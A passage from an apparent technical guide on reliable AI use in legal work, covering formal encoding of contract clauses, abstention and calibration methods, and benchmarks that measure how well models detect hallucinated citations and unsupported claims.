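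Clauses without numbers are harder. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on whether passages from non-disclosure agreements supported, contradicted or left open various claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63.1% of the time from the text alone and 74.5% when it wrote formulas for Z3. The other four models, which were older or smaller, were all less accurate with Z3 than without it. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, fell from 68.4% to 45.3%.

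Some of the formulas contained invented premises, such as a duty that survives the end of the contract. A lawyer who doesn't read formal logic is unlikely to notice them.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to work through the formulas themselves and report what the solver would conclude. The models often reported a definite conclusion where the real solver left the question open. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, although Qwen's figure drops to 28.6% when cases with invalid code are excluded. A buyer should therefore confirm that a product actually runs a solver and keeps a record of the run.

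### Checking the translation

A correct final answer is weak evidence that a program is right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a reference program in DeonticBench that counted a taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer. Each exemption was $2,000, so the program still produced the correct total of $4,000. In another benchmark, the program that produced the official answers omitted an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero, and correcting the program changed 27 of 300 answers.

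A stronger check compares two versions of a rule over every possible input. Han and colleagues randomly chose 50 boxes and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, either to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's code matched the reference code or to find an input on which they differed. Claude Code proved the two versions equivalent for 43 boxes. Six of the other seven differed because of Opus's mistakes. In one, the code looked for a label reading "SpouseDOB", but the form's label ended in a colon, so a spouse born in 1956 never counted as 65 or older. The seventh differed because of an error in the reference code, which used $400,000 instead of $200,000 for some widowed taxpayers.

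Such a check on the two versions of Clause 5.3 could produce an invoice paid 11 days late, for which one program charges $180.82 and the other $16.44. A lawyer can decide which amount is right without reading any code.

Most contracts have no reference version to check a translation against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, instead had a model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver then tested whether the two logical versions matched. On Texas statutes, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed. A match is only partial evidence that a translation is faithful, because a misreading in the first translation can carry through the later ones.

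### When the facts contradict each other

Even a perfect translation of the rule into code gives a wrong answer if the facts are wrong. Suppose the due date is 1 March in the invoice but 31 March in an email. The program accepts only one due date, so the model has to choose. If it chooses the later date, the interest is $493.15 instead of $986.30, and the result doesn't show that the documents conflicted.

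Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, measured how often models overlook such conflicts. They created 108 faulty cases by adding contradictions to SARA cases, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately in the same year. Six models calculated the tax without a solver and could decline to answer. The four most accurate (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) declined at most 15% of the faulty cases. In 63% to 76% of the faulty cases, they gave the same answer as if the contradiction weren't there.

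The remedy was a second call to the same model to check only whether the facts were complete and consistent. If the model reported a contradiction, the system declined to answer. With this check, the six models declined 70% to 83% of the faulty cases, and their accuracy on sound cases fell by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. Solving each case three times and declining when the answers differed would have caught only 11% to 35% of the faulty cases.

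The check worked best on strict contradictions. The four accurate models caught at least 94% of conflicts about filing status but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants, partly because a child isn't always a dependant in law. Sadowski and Chudziak did not test conflicting dates or amounts, and they accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, which is too loose for an invoice. Still, the check needs only one extra call, and a firm can run it before the model reduces the documents to a single set of inputs.

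### Terms that resist encoding

Many contract terms have no formula. Whether a supplier used "reasonable efforts" to deliver depends on its circumstances, on what others in the trade would have done and on how courts have read the phrase. Defining the phrase in code as three attempts in ten days would change the contract. Sójka and Kowalczyk's system does not support such standards.

The usual approach is to encode only the terms that a contract states precisely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) includes thresholds, expiry dates, access permissions and value caps among these terms. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a similar division of work between a program and a language model for checking medical bills. The program determines which version of the rules applies, whether each billing code exists and whether the quantities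 exceed the maximum. The language model then judges whether the medical records meet the rules' requirements.

Both designs send the remaining questions to a model by default. For a contract, a lawyer seems the better choice, because a model judging what is reasonable can make any of the errors the code was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle an open question, then asking a lawyer only about those. In one of their examples, an agreement limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". Whether this rules out all unstated purposes depends on whether the agreement states that purpose, which a lawyer can quickly check.

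The program can also show how much money depends on the lawyer's judgement. If Clause 5.3 excused a customer who had made reasonable efforts to pay on time, the code would need one more input, the lawyer's yes or no on whether the efforts were reasonable. It could calculate both results in advance, zero and $986.30, so the lawyer could decide whether the question is worth an hour's work.

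## Making a system decline when it lacks support

A lawyer who has to check every answer saves little time, so a useful system refers only the answers that are likely to be wrong to the lawyer for checking. Developers have five main ways to make a system decline to answer.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to decline when support is missing | Only a prompt | The same wording makes one model decline nearly everything and another very little |
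| Stated confidence | A request for a figure, and graded answers to check the figures against | Models often state high confidence in wrong answers |
| Agreement between repeated answers or different models | Two or more calls for each question | An error that all the calls share gets through |
| Training that rewards declining | Access to the model's weights, and time to train it | How often the model declines is hard to change afterwards |
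| An external threshold on a confidence score | A score for each answer, and graded examples | The threshold stops working when the documents change |

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why a buyer needs both figures. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. On 2,000 contract questions, the first would make one mistake and leave 1,900 questions for a lawyer, while the second would make 160 mistakes and leave 400.

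A model that answers only 5% of questions and is right on 99% of those isn't necessarily better at recognising its own mistakes than a model that answers more. The second model might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in. A fair comparison therefore has both models answer the same share of questions, known as coverage.

### Telling the model to decline

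The easiest way to make a model decline is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on 100 questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. The models had to answer using only the passages provided. In some runs, the researchers left out the passage containing the answer and all other passages on the same topic.

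The models correctly declined 95% of the time when the remaining passages were random, but only 74% of the time when a keyword search had chosen passages that resembled the question. A real search tool also returns the passages most similar to the question, so the lower figure is a better guide to how models behave in practice.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. In Zong and colleagues' test, permission to say "I don't know" cut GPT-5 mini's coverage to 29%. With the same permission, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. Raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 hardly changed GPT-5 mini's risk (41.8% before and 42.5% after).

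### Asking the model how sure it is

A system can require a confidence figure with each answer and decline when the figure is low. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?*, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, had to pick a cited case's holding from a list and give a confidence figure. When the right holding was missing, it picked a wrong one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Rejecting every answer with confidence below 90% removed many of these errors, but a firm would need graded answers to choose the cut-off.

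A model may also express uncertainty when asked, then write an answer without taking it into account. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini expressed uncertainty about every civil statute when questioned directly, but still cited statute articles in 89.7% of its answers to questions that didn't request citations.

Developers can correct overconfident scores with calibration methods, which compare the scores with results on graded examples. A common one, logistic calibration, turns a raw score z into a probability:

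> probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

The developer picks the α and β that best fit the graded examples. With no correction (α = 1, β = 0), a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%. If the best fit is α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, the same score corresponds to 73%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Qwen3-14B on a set of trivia questions. The system showed an answer only if the answer's probability was above a threshold, first 65% and then 85%. Over the two settings, calibration lowered coverage from 71.0% to 20.2% and risk from 35.7% to 23.0%.

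Logistic calibration doesn't normally change the order of the scores, so it can't help when a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. Terven and colleagues therefore also trained a copy of the model on 8,000 graded answers to do the scoring. The copy ranked the answers better, which raised coverage to 30.9% and lowered risk to 14.5%.

### Asking more than once

Another sign of trouble is a model that gives different answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, the main score in Dong and Shinnou's experiments, measures this. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how widely they are spread. In its simplest form:

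> semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives ten answers about an appeal deadline. If all ten are "30 days", the entropy is zero. Eight answers of "30 days" and two of "60 days" give 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. The system declines to answer when the entropy is above a set level. Legal answers need to be grouped carefully, because "30 days" and "one month" can be different deadlines.

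Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals only the errors it makes inconsistently. A model that overlooks the longer deadline for cases against a federal agency may answer "30 days" ten times out of ten. A different model is a better check if it tends to make different mistakes.

### When the right holding is missing

A decision model chooses from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. For example, given three possible holdings and "none of these", it might return 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.70. Developers build these models from ordinary language models. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026, after training it to make its probabilities match how often each option is right.

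*Commit or Abstain?*, from October 2026, tests whether four decision models and six generative models decline when the right authority is missing. It uses the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case and states its holding. The test hides the holding, and the model has to pick it from five similarly worded candidates.

In 1,670 of the items, the experiment replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings". The other 3,644 items also included this option, but as a wrong answer.

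| Model | Type | Picked a holding when the right one was missing | Declined when the right one was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
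| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Jev picked one in 30%, but it also declined to answer 26% of the items that had a right answer.

Jev was more cautious than Gemini 3.8 Flash but gave wrong citations almost as often, because it more often chose the wrong holding when the right one was on the list. The published figures imply that Jev gave a wrong citation on about 18% of all items and Gemini on about 19%. Jev abstained unnecessarily on another 18% of all items, compared with 3% for Gemini.

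An advantage of a decision model is that users can adjust its threshold for declining. If pplx-decider's threshold were set so that it declined unnecessarily as often as Gemini, it would recognise 57.7% of the items with no correct holding. Gemini recognised 62.2%, so it was still slightly better at telling when to decline. But on the original task, where every item has a correct answer, pplx-decider matched Gemini's 88% accuracy at about 1/55 of the cost.

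The strongest systems of late 2026 might do better than the six generative models in this test, which all come from their makers' cheaper ranges. Five of the six ran with reasoning turned on but at its lowest setting, and the sixth, GPT-4o mini, has no reasoning setting. The test also covers only one way for authority to be missing. It leaves out, for example, overruled cases and cases from the wrong jurisdiction.

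### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

The experiment also combined the two types of model. Under its agreement rule, the system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider picks the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. These are the results for every 1,000 items:

| Result | Gemini alone | With the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 30 | 127 |

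The rule prevents 90 wrong citations and adds 97 unnecessary reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.08 times as harmful as an unnecessary review (97 / 90). If a wrong citation is five times as harmful, the rule reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 950 unnecessary reviews to 597.

These figures count a review as unnecessary only if the right holding was on the list. A lawyer also has to review the items the system was right to decline. With those included, the published figures imply that the system declined at least 35% of all items under the rule, compared with about 23% for Gemini alone.

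The break-even figure also depends on how often the right authority is missing, as it was in nearly a third of the test items. If it is missing less often in a firm's own research, the rule will prevent fewer errors per extra review, so a wrong citation will have to cost more for the rule to break even.

### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

Dong and Shinnou, in their July 2026 paper, give a method for choosing a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a firm wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong. It would take these steps:

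1. Collect past questions like those the system will face, each from a different contract, and have a lawyer write the right answers.
2. Fix a short list of possible thresholds before seeing any results. Divide the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee among them, so that each of five thresholds gets 1%.
3. Run the system, record a confidence score for each answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
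4. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them. Then use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers with an upper limit of no more than 5%. If every threshold fails, the system can't meet the target on this evidence.

An invented test with 1,000 questions might produce these results:

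| Minimum confidence | Answers accepted | Errors | Upper limit on error rate | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 1 | 3.3% | Yes |
| 95% | 400 | 6 | 3.6% | Yes |
| 90% | 550 | 14 | 4.6% | Yes |
| 80% | 700 | 35 | 7.3% | No |
| 70% | 850 | 80 | 12.0% | No |

The firm would choose a cutoff of 90%, and the system would answer 55% of the questions. At 80%, exactly 5% of the accepted answers in the sample were wrong, but the true rate could easily be higher. The confidence scores only have to rank enough of the right answers above the wrong ones, so they don't need to be accurate probabilities.

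Dong and Shinnou tested seven older models on general-knowledge questions. On one set of trivia questions, with a 5% error limit, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of the questions and got 4.2% of those answers wrong. When it answered every question, it got 11.5% wrong.

Vicuna 7B had no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 trials. In the remaining trial, the method approved a threshold, and the model then got 5.7% of its answers wrong on new questions. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits how often the method approves a bad threshold. But a single pass is probably luck when a system nearly always fails.

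In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou also left out the correction in step 2 and tried every score in the sample as a threshold. They justify this with a technique that tests thresholds in order, but that technique has to stop at the first failure, and their procedure continues past it. The error rates mostly stayed below the limits, but the strict guarantee doesn't cover the published results, so a firm should keep the correction.

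### When the new documents differ

The guarantee holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the graded examples. Suppose 2% of a system's accepted answers about supply contracts are wrong, but 20% of its accepted answers about scanned leases are. If leases account for 5% of the accepted answers in the test, the overall risk is 2.9%, and the system may well pass. If the firm then takes on a property client and half of the accepted answers concern leases, the risk rises to 11%, although the model and the threshold have not changed.

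Terven and colleagues saw a large change of this kind with ordinary calibration. They fitted their scoring model on one set of factual questions and used it unchanged on another. With an 85% threshold, no more than 15% of the answers shown should be wrong. The actual error rate was 11.3% on the original set and 33.8% on the new one.

Part of the increase may come from the automatic grader, which rejected some correct answers. But even after the researchers corrected the grades they had reviewed, the system scored no better on the new set than a system that declined every question.

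A firm can reduce this danger by setting a separate threshold for each type of document. It can send documents of a new type to a person until it has graded enough examples to set one.

### Reasoning models and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as those that leave out a necessary fact, assume something false, or have no known answer. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were trained from.

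Giving one of these models more time to reason made its answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or worse. Often, a reasoning model's intermediate steps expressed doubt but its final answer was still definite. Instructing the models to decline helped but did not solve the problem.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% may not apply to current systems. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and also finds that the reasoning models are worse at abstaining.

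The likely cause is that developers train reasoning models mostly on problems with known answers and reward only correct ones, which encourages guessing, as ordinary tests do. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models can detect unsolvable problems, even when they go on to answer them. If they can, a little training might be enough to make them decline. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single example can change when a reasoning model abstains.

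### What training to decline adds

Training can reward declining directly. One method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an external threshold on three small models. At the same coverage, the models that had this training made fewer errors on average than the original models with a threshold. To find out why, the researchers divided the improvement into two parts:

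> errors left = original errors − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it declines 20 questions, including 15 it previously got wrong. Among the other 80, it corrects four more answers than it spoils. That leaves 11 wrong answers (30 − 15 − 4), so the risk is 11/80, or 13.75%.

TruthRL was no better than a threshold on semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. On average, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

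Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and had the system abstain when a confidence score fell below a threshold. A small program computed the score from the model's internal activity. At the same coverage, this method's risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons.

The threshold is also easier to adjust. Changing TruthRL's reward for declining from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining the model moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain from changing how they trained Qwen3-14B to abstain. One obstacle they describe is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If none of them abstains, changing the penalty for answering changes every score by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the change.

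Training a model to abstain doesn't always require graded answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained six small models to say "I'm not sure" wherever the original model had given its own answer a low probability. They detected no difference in error rates between this method and training on graded answers. But the method can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, which accounted for 36% of all items.

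A model trained to choose between legal answers can learn to judge them by length instead of quality. Franzone and colleagues trained models to choose the better of two legal answers, as a step towards training systems to abstain. In their data, refusals averaged about 12 tokens and unsupported answers about 100, so a model could use length alone to decide which to prefer. Training on these examples raised Ministral 8B's accuracy only from 59% to 62%, but accuracy reached 82% after they evened out the lengths. They did not test whether this improvement leads to better legal answers.

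An external threshold looks like the better starting point for most firms, because they can set it differently for each task and don't need access to the model's weights. But the evidence against training models to abstain comes from small models answering short factual questions, so it may not hold for large models or legal work.

### The cost of declining too often

The models in Franzone and colleagues' test also declined questions they could have answered. When they had only the passage with the answer, they attempted 81% of the questions. With other passages mixed in, this fell to between 70% and 79%. One question was whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the passage, the court *may* excuse a juror who can't be impartial. This is enough to answer "no", but one model replied that the context was insufficient.

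In a law firm, an unnecessary abstention costs a lawyer's time, but someone without a lawyer may have nobody else to ask.

A test that grades only the answers a system gives won't show how many right answers it withholds. Zong and colleagues measure this by asking the model for its best guess after it declines. When simply allowed to decline, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers but gave only 47% of its right ones. With a fuller prompt that included a request for a confidence figure, the points for each outcome and principles of honesty, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its right ones. A firm can run the same test on questions it has already answered.

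When a question lacks a necessary fact, asking for it is more useful than declining. People without lawyers may not know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research in which models assumed missing facts without saying so 41.1% of the time.

A system can also decline only part of a task. If it finds the liability cap in a contract but can't determine whether an exception applies, it can quote the cap, list the clauses it searched and refer the exception to a lawyer. The lawyer then has to answer one question rather than review the whole contract.

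## Checking citations, quotations and claims

A system that declines to answer when it is unsure will still get some answers wrong, so somebody has to check its citations. A citation can fail in six main ways. A database lookup finds some of these failures in a second, while others can take a lawyer an hour of reading to find.

### Six checks on one citation

Suppose a model writes this for the customer's brief against the supplier:

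> Courts do not enforce liability caps between businesses. A cap "shall not shelter the supplier." *Harrow v. Pell Freight Co.*, 1204 F.3d 311, 318 (9th Cir. 2014).

The series has no volume 1204, so a real check of the citation would fail immediately. The table instead assumes that the volume exists and that the court wrote on page 316, "A cap on liability shall not shelter the supplier that breaks its contract on purpose."

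| Check | What settles it | Result for *Harrow* |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A lookup of 1204 F.3d 311 | Pass |
| Do the name and the reference match? | The same lookup | Pass |
| Do the quoted words appear? | A word search of the opinion | Pass, although the sentence goes on |
| Is the pincite right? | A copy with page numbers | Fail, because the words are on page 316 |
| Does the source support the claim? | Reading the opinion | Fail, because the court ruled only on deliberate breaches |
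| Is it still good law? | A list of later decisions, then reading them | Fail, if a higher court has since overruled it |

A brief with this citation would pass every check that most software runs, and it would still mislead the judge.

A program can compare the name with the reference, but it has to allow for abbreviations such as "FOP" for "Fraternal Order of Police". This check is necessary because an invented reference can land on a real case. In the ChatGPT experiment by Liu and colleagues, one citation read "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision at that address is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

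The program also has to test each quotation separately. In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), one sentence in a brief attributed two quotations to the same real case, and the court found that the case did not contain the second one.

Pincites are harder for a program to check, because publishers print the same decision with different page numbers. *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* starts on page 100 in one series and page 599 in another. If the brief paraphrases the case instead of quoting it, someone also has to judge whether the cited page supports the paraphrase.

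Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing the case and flags those that overrule or question it. The main American citators are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. If there is a flag, the reader still has to work out whether the later court rejected the point the brief cites the case for or some other part of the decision. A case with no flag can also be a bad source. Lexis+ AI, for example, cited one for an abandoned test on abortion laws.

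### How well models find planted errors

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published LePhantomCite, a benchmark that measures how well models carry out all of these checks except the last. It has 1,300 short texts, of which 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. Older language models wrote the other 300 texts, each a one-sentence statement of a case's holding, and 258 of them are wrong.

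There are five types of error:

- a citation to a case that does not exist
- a case name that belongs to a different reference
- a wrong pincite
- a quotation with one or two words replaced by synonyms
- a claim that the case does not support

Five models worked as agents, choosing their own searches and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Each kept a running list of the citations, quotations and claims in the excerpt and marked every item as correct, hallucinated or pending. Each model had up to 30 steps, in which it could look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of American court opinions), search the text of an opinion, or search the web. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which managed the search with its own software.

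The table gives recall (the share of errors found) for each type of error on the 390 test texts, then overall recall, precision (the share of flags that were right) and F1.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-8B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.9% | 58.1% | 93.5% |
| Name does not match | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 83.8% |
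| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 42.9% | 31.0% | 71.7% |
| Unsupported claim | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 45.8% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| **Recall, all errors** | 84.4% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 55.1% | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| **Precision** | 40.8% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 76.1% |
| **F1** | 55.0% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 30.5% | 18.6% | 68.8% |

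The paper's detailed results show that GPT-5 had little trouble detecting altered quotations, while the two weakest models missed more than half. The summary nevertheless lists altered quotations among the errors that all the models struggle with most, alongside GPT-5's figure of 95.2%. A firm doesn't need a model for this check, because a word search would catch every synonym substituted into a quotation.

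Searching made a large difference. Without the agent's tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, and its precision was slightly lower too.

Two of the high scores probably overstate the models' ability. Liu and colleagues created fake cases using the names of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A model may recognise such a name as false without looking anything up, but chatbots usually attribute the cases they invent to real law reports. The one-sentence holdings, 86% of which are wrong, account for 258 of the benchmark's 416 unsupported claims. A checker could score well on these holdings by flagging all of them, without reading any cases.

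GPT-5 was also slow, averaging 15.3 steps per text. A text contains about 3.5 citations on average, so a brief with 100 citations would take around 440 steps at the same pace. The published rates imply that GPT-5 missed 49 of the 314 errors in the test, 18 of them because it reached the 30-step limit. It looked up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of the texts, often because it repeated a failed search instead of concluding that the case was invented.

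The agents found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a case in volume 276 that the brief placed in volume 216.

### False alarms when errors are rare

The paper's summary gives GPT-5's recall and F1 but not its precision, which a buyer needs just as much. Precision follows from the other two:

> precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

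GPT-5's F1 of 0.550 and recall of 0.844 imply a precision of 0.408. This assumes that the researchers calculated F1 from the overall precision and recall, rather than averaging separate scores for each text. The detailed results confirm this, since the listed precision and recall reproduce the listed F1 for every system. GPT-5 therefore flagged about 650 passages, of which about 265 contained an error and about 385 were false alarms.

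In ordinary work, a larger share of alarms would be false, because errors are rarer there than in the benchmark, where nearly a quarter of the citations (1,107 of 4,499) contain one. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong in the ChatGPT experiment, not counting misgrounding. The next table shows the expected results for 1,000 citations if each system kept its recall and its rate of false alarms per correct citation from the benchmark.

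| Citations with an error | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6%, as in the benchmark | 208 | 301 | 41% | 154 | 49 | 76% |
| 10% | 84 | 360 | 19% | 63 | 58 | 52% |
| 5% | 42 | 380 | 10% | 31 | 61 | 34% |
| 1% | 8 | 395 | 2% | 6 | 64 | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations and five errors, GPT-5 would raise about 42 flags, four of them for real errors. A lawyer who has to look into 42 flags might as well check the whole brief. Claude Code would raise about nine flags and find three of the errors. Which is better depends on whether a lawyer will read every cited case anyway. If so, Claude Code's short list is a useful extra check, but otherwise the two errors it misses will still be in the brief when it reaches the judge.

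These projections are rough because the mix of errors in a real brief will differ from the benchmark's. But any checker with a steady rate of false alarms will have this problem, which gets worse as the drafting model improves.

### Does the case support the claim?

Whether a case supports a claim is the hardest of these questions to automate, and the PARCEL benchmark tests only that. *When Citations Mislead?* describes how researchers built it from 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. The claims are explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that a cap does not protect a supplier that breaks the contract on purpose)". Some real filings contain parentheticals that models invented. In *Seither Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation*, Judge F. Kay Behm (2025) imposed sanctions over the use of AI after finding real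 cases cited with apparently fabricated quotations or parentheticals.

A language model wrote 849 claims that the decisions support. It then altered them to produce 1,698 claims that the decisions contradict and 849 that they do not address, for a total of 3,396. To contradict a decision, it might change "affirmed" to "reversed", remove a condition, or attribute the majority's view to a dissenting judge. To go beyond a decision, it might add a plausible detail, such as the length of a defendant's sentence, or mention an earlier case that the court did not discuss.

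Seven models received the full opinion and one claim, and had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not found". The most dangerous mistake is to accept a claim that the opinion doesn't support. The paper calls the frequency of this mistake the false entailment rate:

> false entailment rate = unsupported claims marked "supported" / all unsupported claims

| Model | Accuracy | Accepted when the opinion contradicts the claim | Accepted when the opinion does not address it |
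|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every model accepted unsupported claims more often than claims that the opinion contradicts. This is probably because a model can find a contradiction in the text, but has to rule out every passage to establish that support is missing. The paper's overall false entailment rates range from 3.5% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 19.2% for Llama. These rates give contradicted claims twice the weight of unsupported ones because there are twice as many of them. GLM-4.7's overall rate is 4.0%, but if most of the bad claims in a firm's drafts simply lack support, the firm can expect a rate closer to 9.6%.

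Models had the most trouble with claims about an earlier case that the court never discussed. Their average accuracy was 72%, and Llama's was only 24%. A program could catch many of these claims by searching the opinion for the earlier case's name. Models also had some trouble telling the majority from a dissent (86% accuracy). A word search can't settle that, because both are in the same document.

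### Fewer false alarms with the opinion in hand

On average, the seven models rejected only 2.2% of the supported claims. Suppose a checker with their average rates reviewed 1,000 claims, 50 of which lacked support. It would flag about 42 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 21 supported claims, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. If the same share of claims lacked support, about one in ten flags from GPT-5's agent in LePhantomCite would be correct. The two benchmarks differ too much for a strict comparison, but PARCEL gave each model the right opinion and a single question, while the LePhantomCite agents had to pick out the claims, find the cases and keep track of everything at once. A sensible design would have a program fetch the opinion and ask a model about one claim at a time.

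Using several models may also help. *When Citations Mislead?* proposes majority voting, among other methods, but requiring all seven models to agree would work much better. A majority vote could be wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), because at least four models got each of them wrong, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview alone was wrong on about 3%. All seven were wrong on only eight claims (0.2%). However, a person would have to read the claims on which the models disagree, which are at least 19% of the total because Llama alone got that many wrong. Dropping Llama would reduce the reading, and a cheap decision model could give a second opinion in its place.

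### Are PARCEL's claims like real ones?

PARCEL is probably easier than real work in some ways. Each false claim differs from a true one in a single planned respect, whereas a lawyer may stretch a holding gradually, to the point where reasonable readers disagree about it. The model is also given recent, complete decisions and never has to find them. The style of the claims could favour Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which came first, because it extracted the examples from real briefs on which the researchers modelled the claims, and it may have written the claims too.

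In other ways the test is harder than catching real hallucinations, because the model that altered the claims had the full opinion and instructions to stay on topic and keep to the judge's vocabulary. Real hallucinations are often cruder. The Pennsylvania filing, for example, cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on a subject the case doesn't discuss.

Some of the labels are also disputable. One claim describes an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion identifies the offence only as a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. The benchmark's answer is "not found", so a model that matched the section to the offence and marked the claim as supported lost the point. Most lawyers would accept the description. The strict label makes sense for a checker that must rely only on the opinion, but a firm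 that adopted it would send accurate sentences back for correction.

The effect of all this on the scores is uncertain. The gap between contradiction and missing support appears in all seven models, so it is more likely than the 97% figure to hold for real briefs.

### When a correction hides the error

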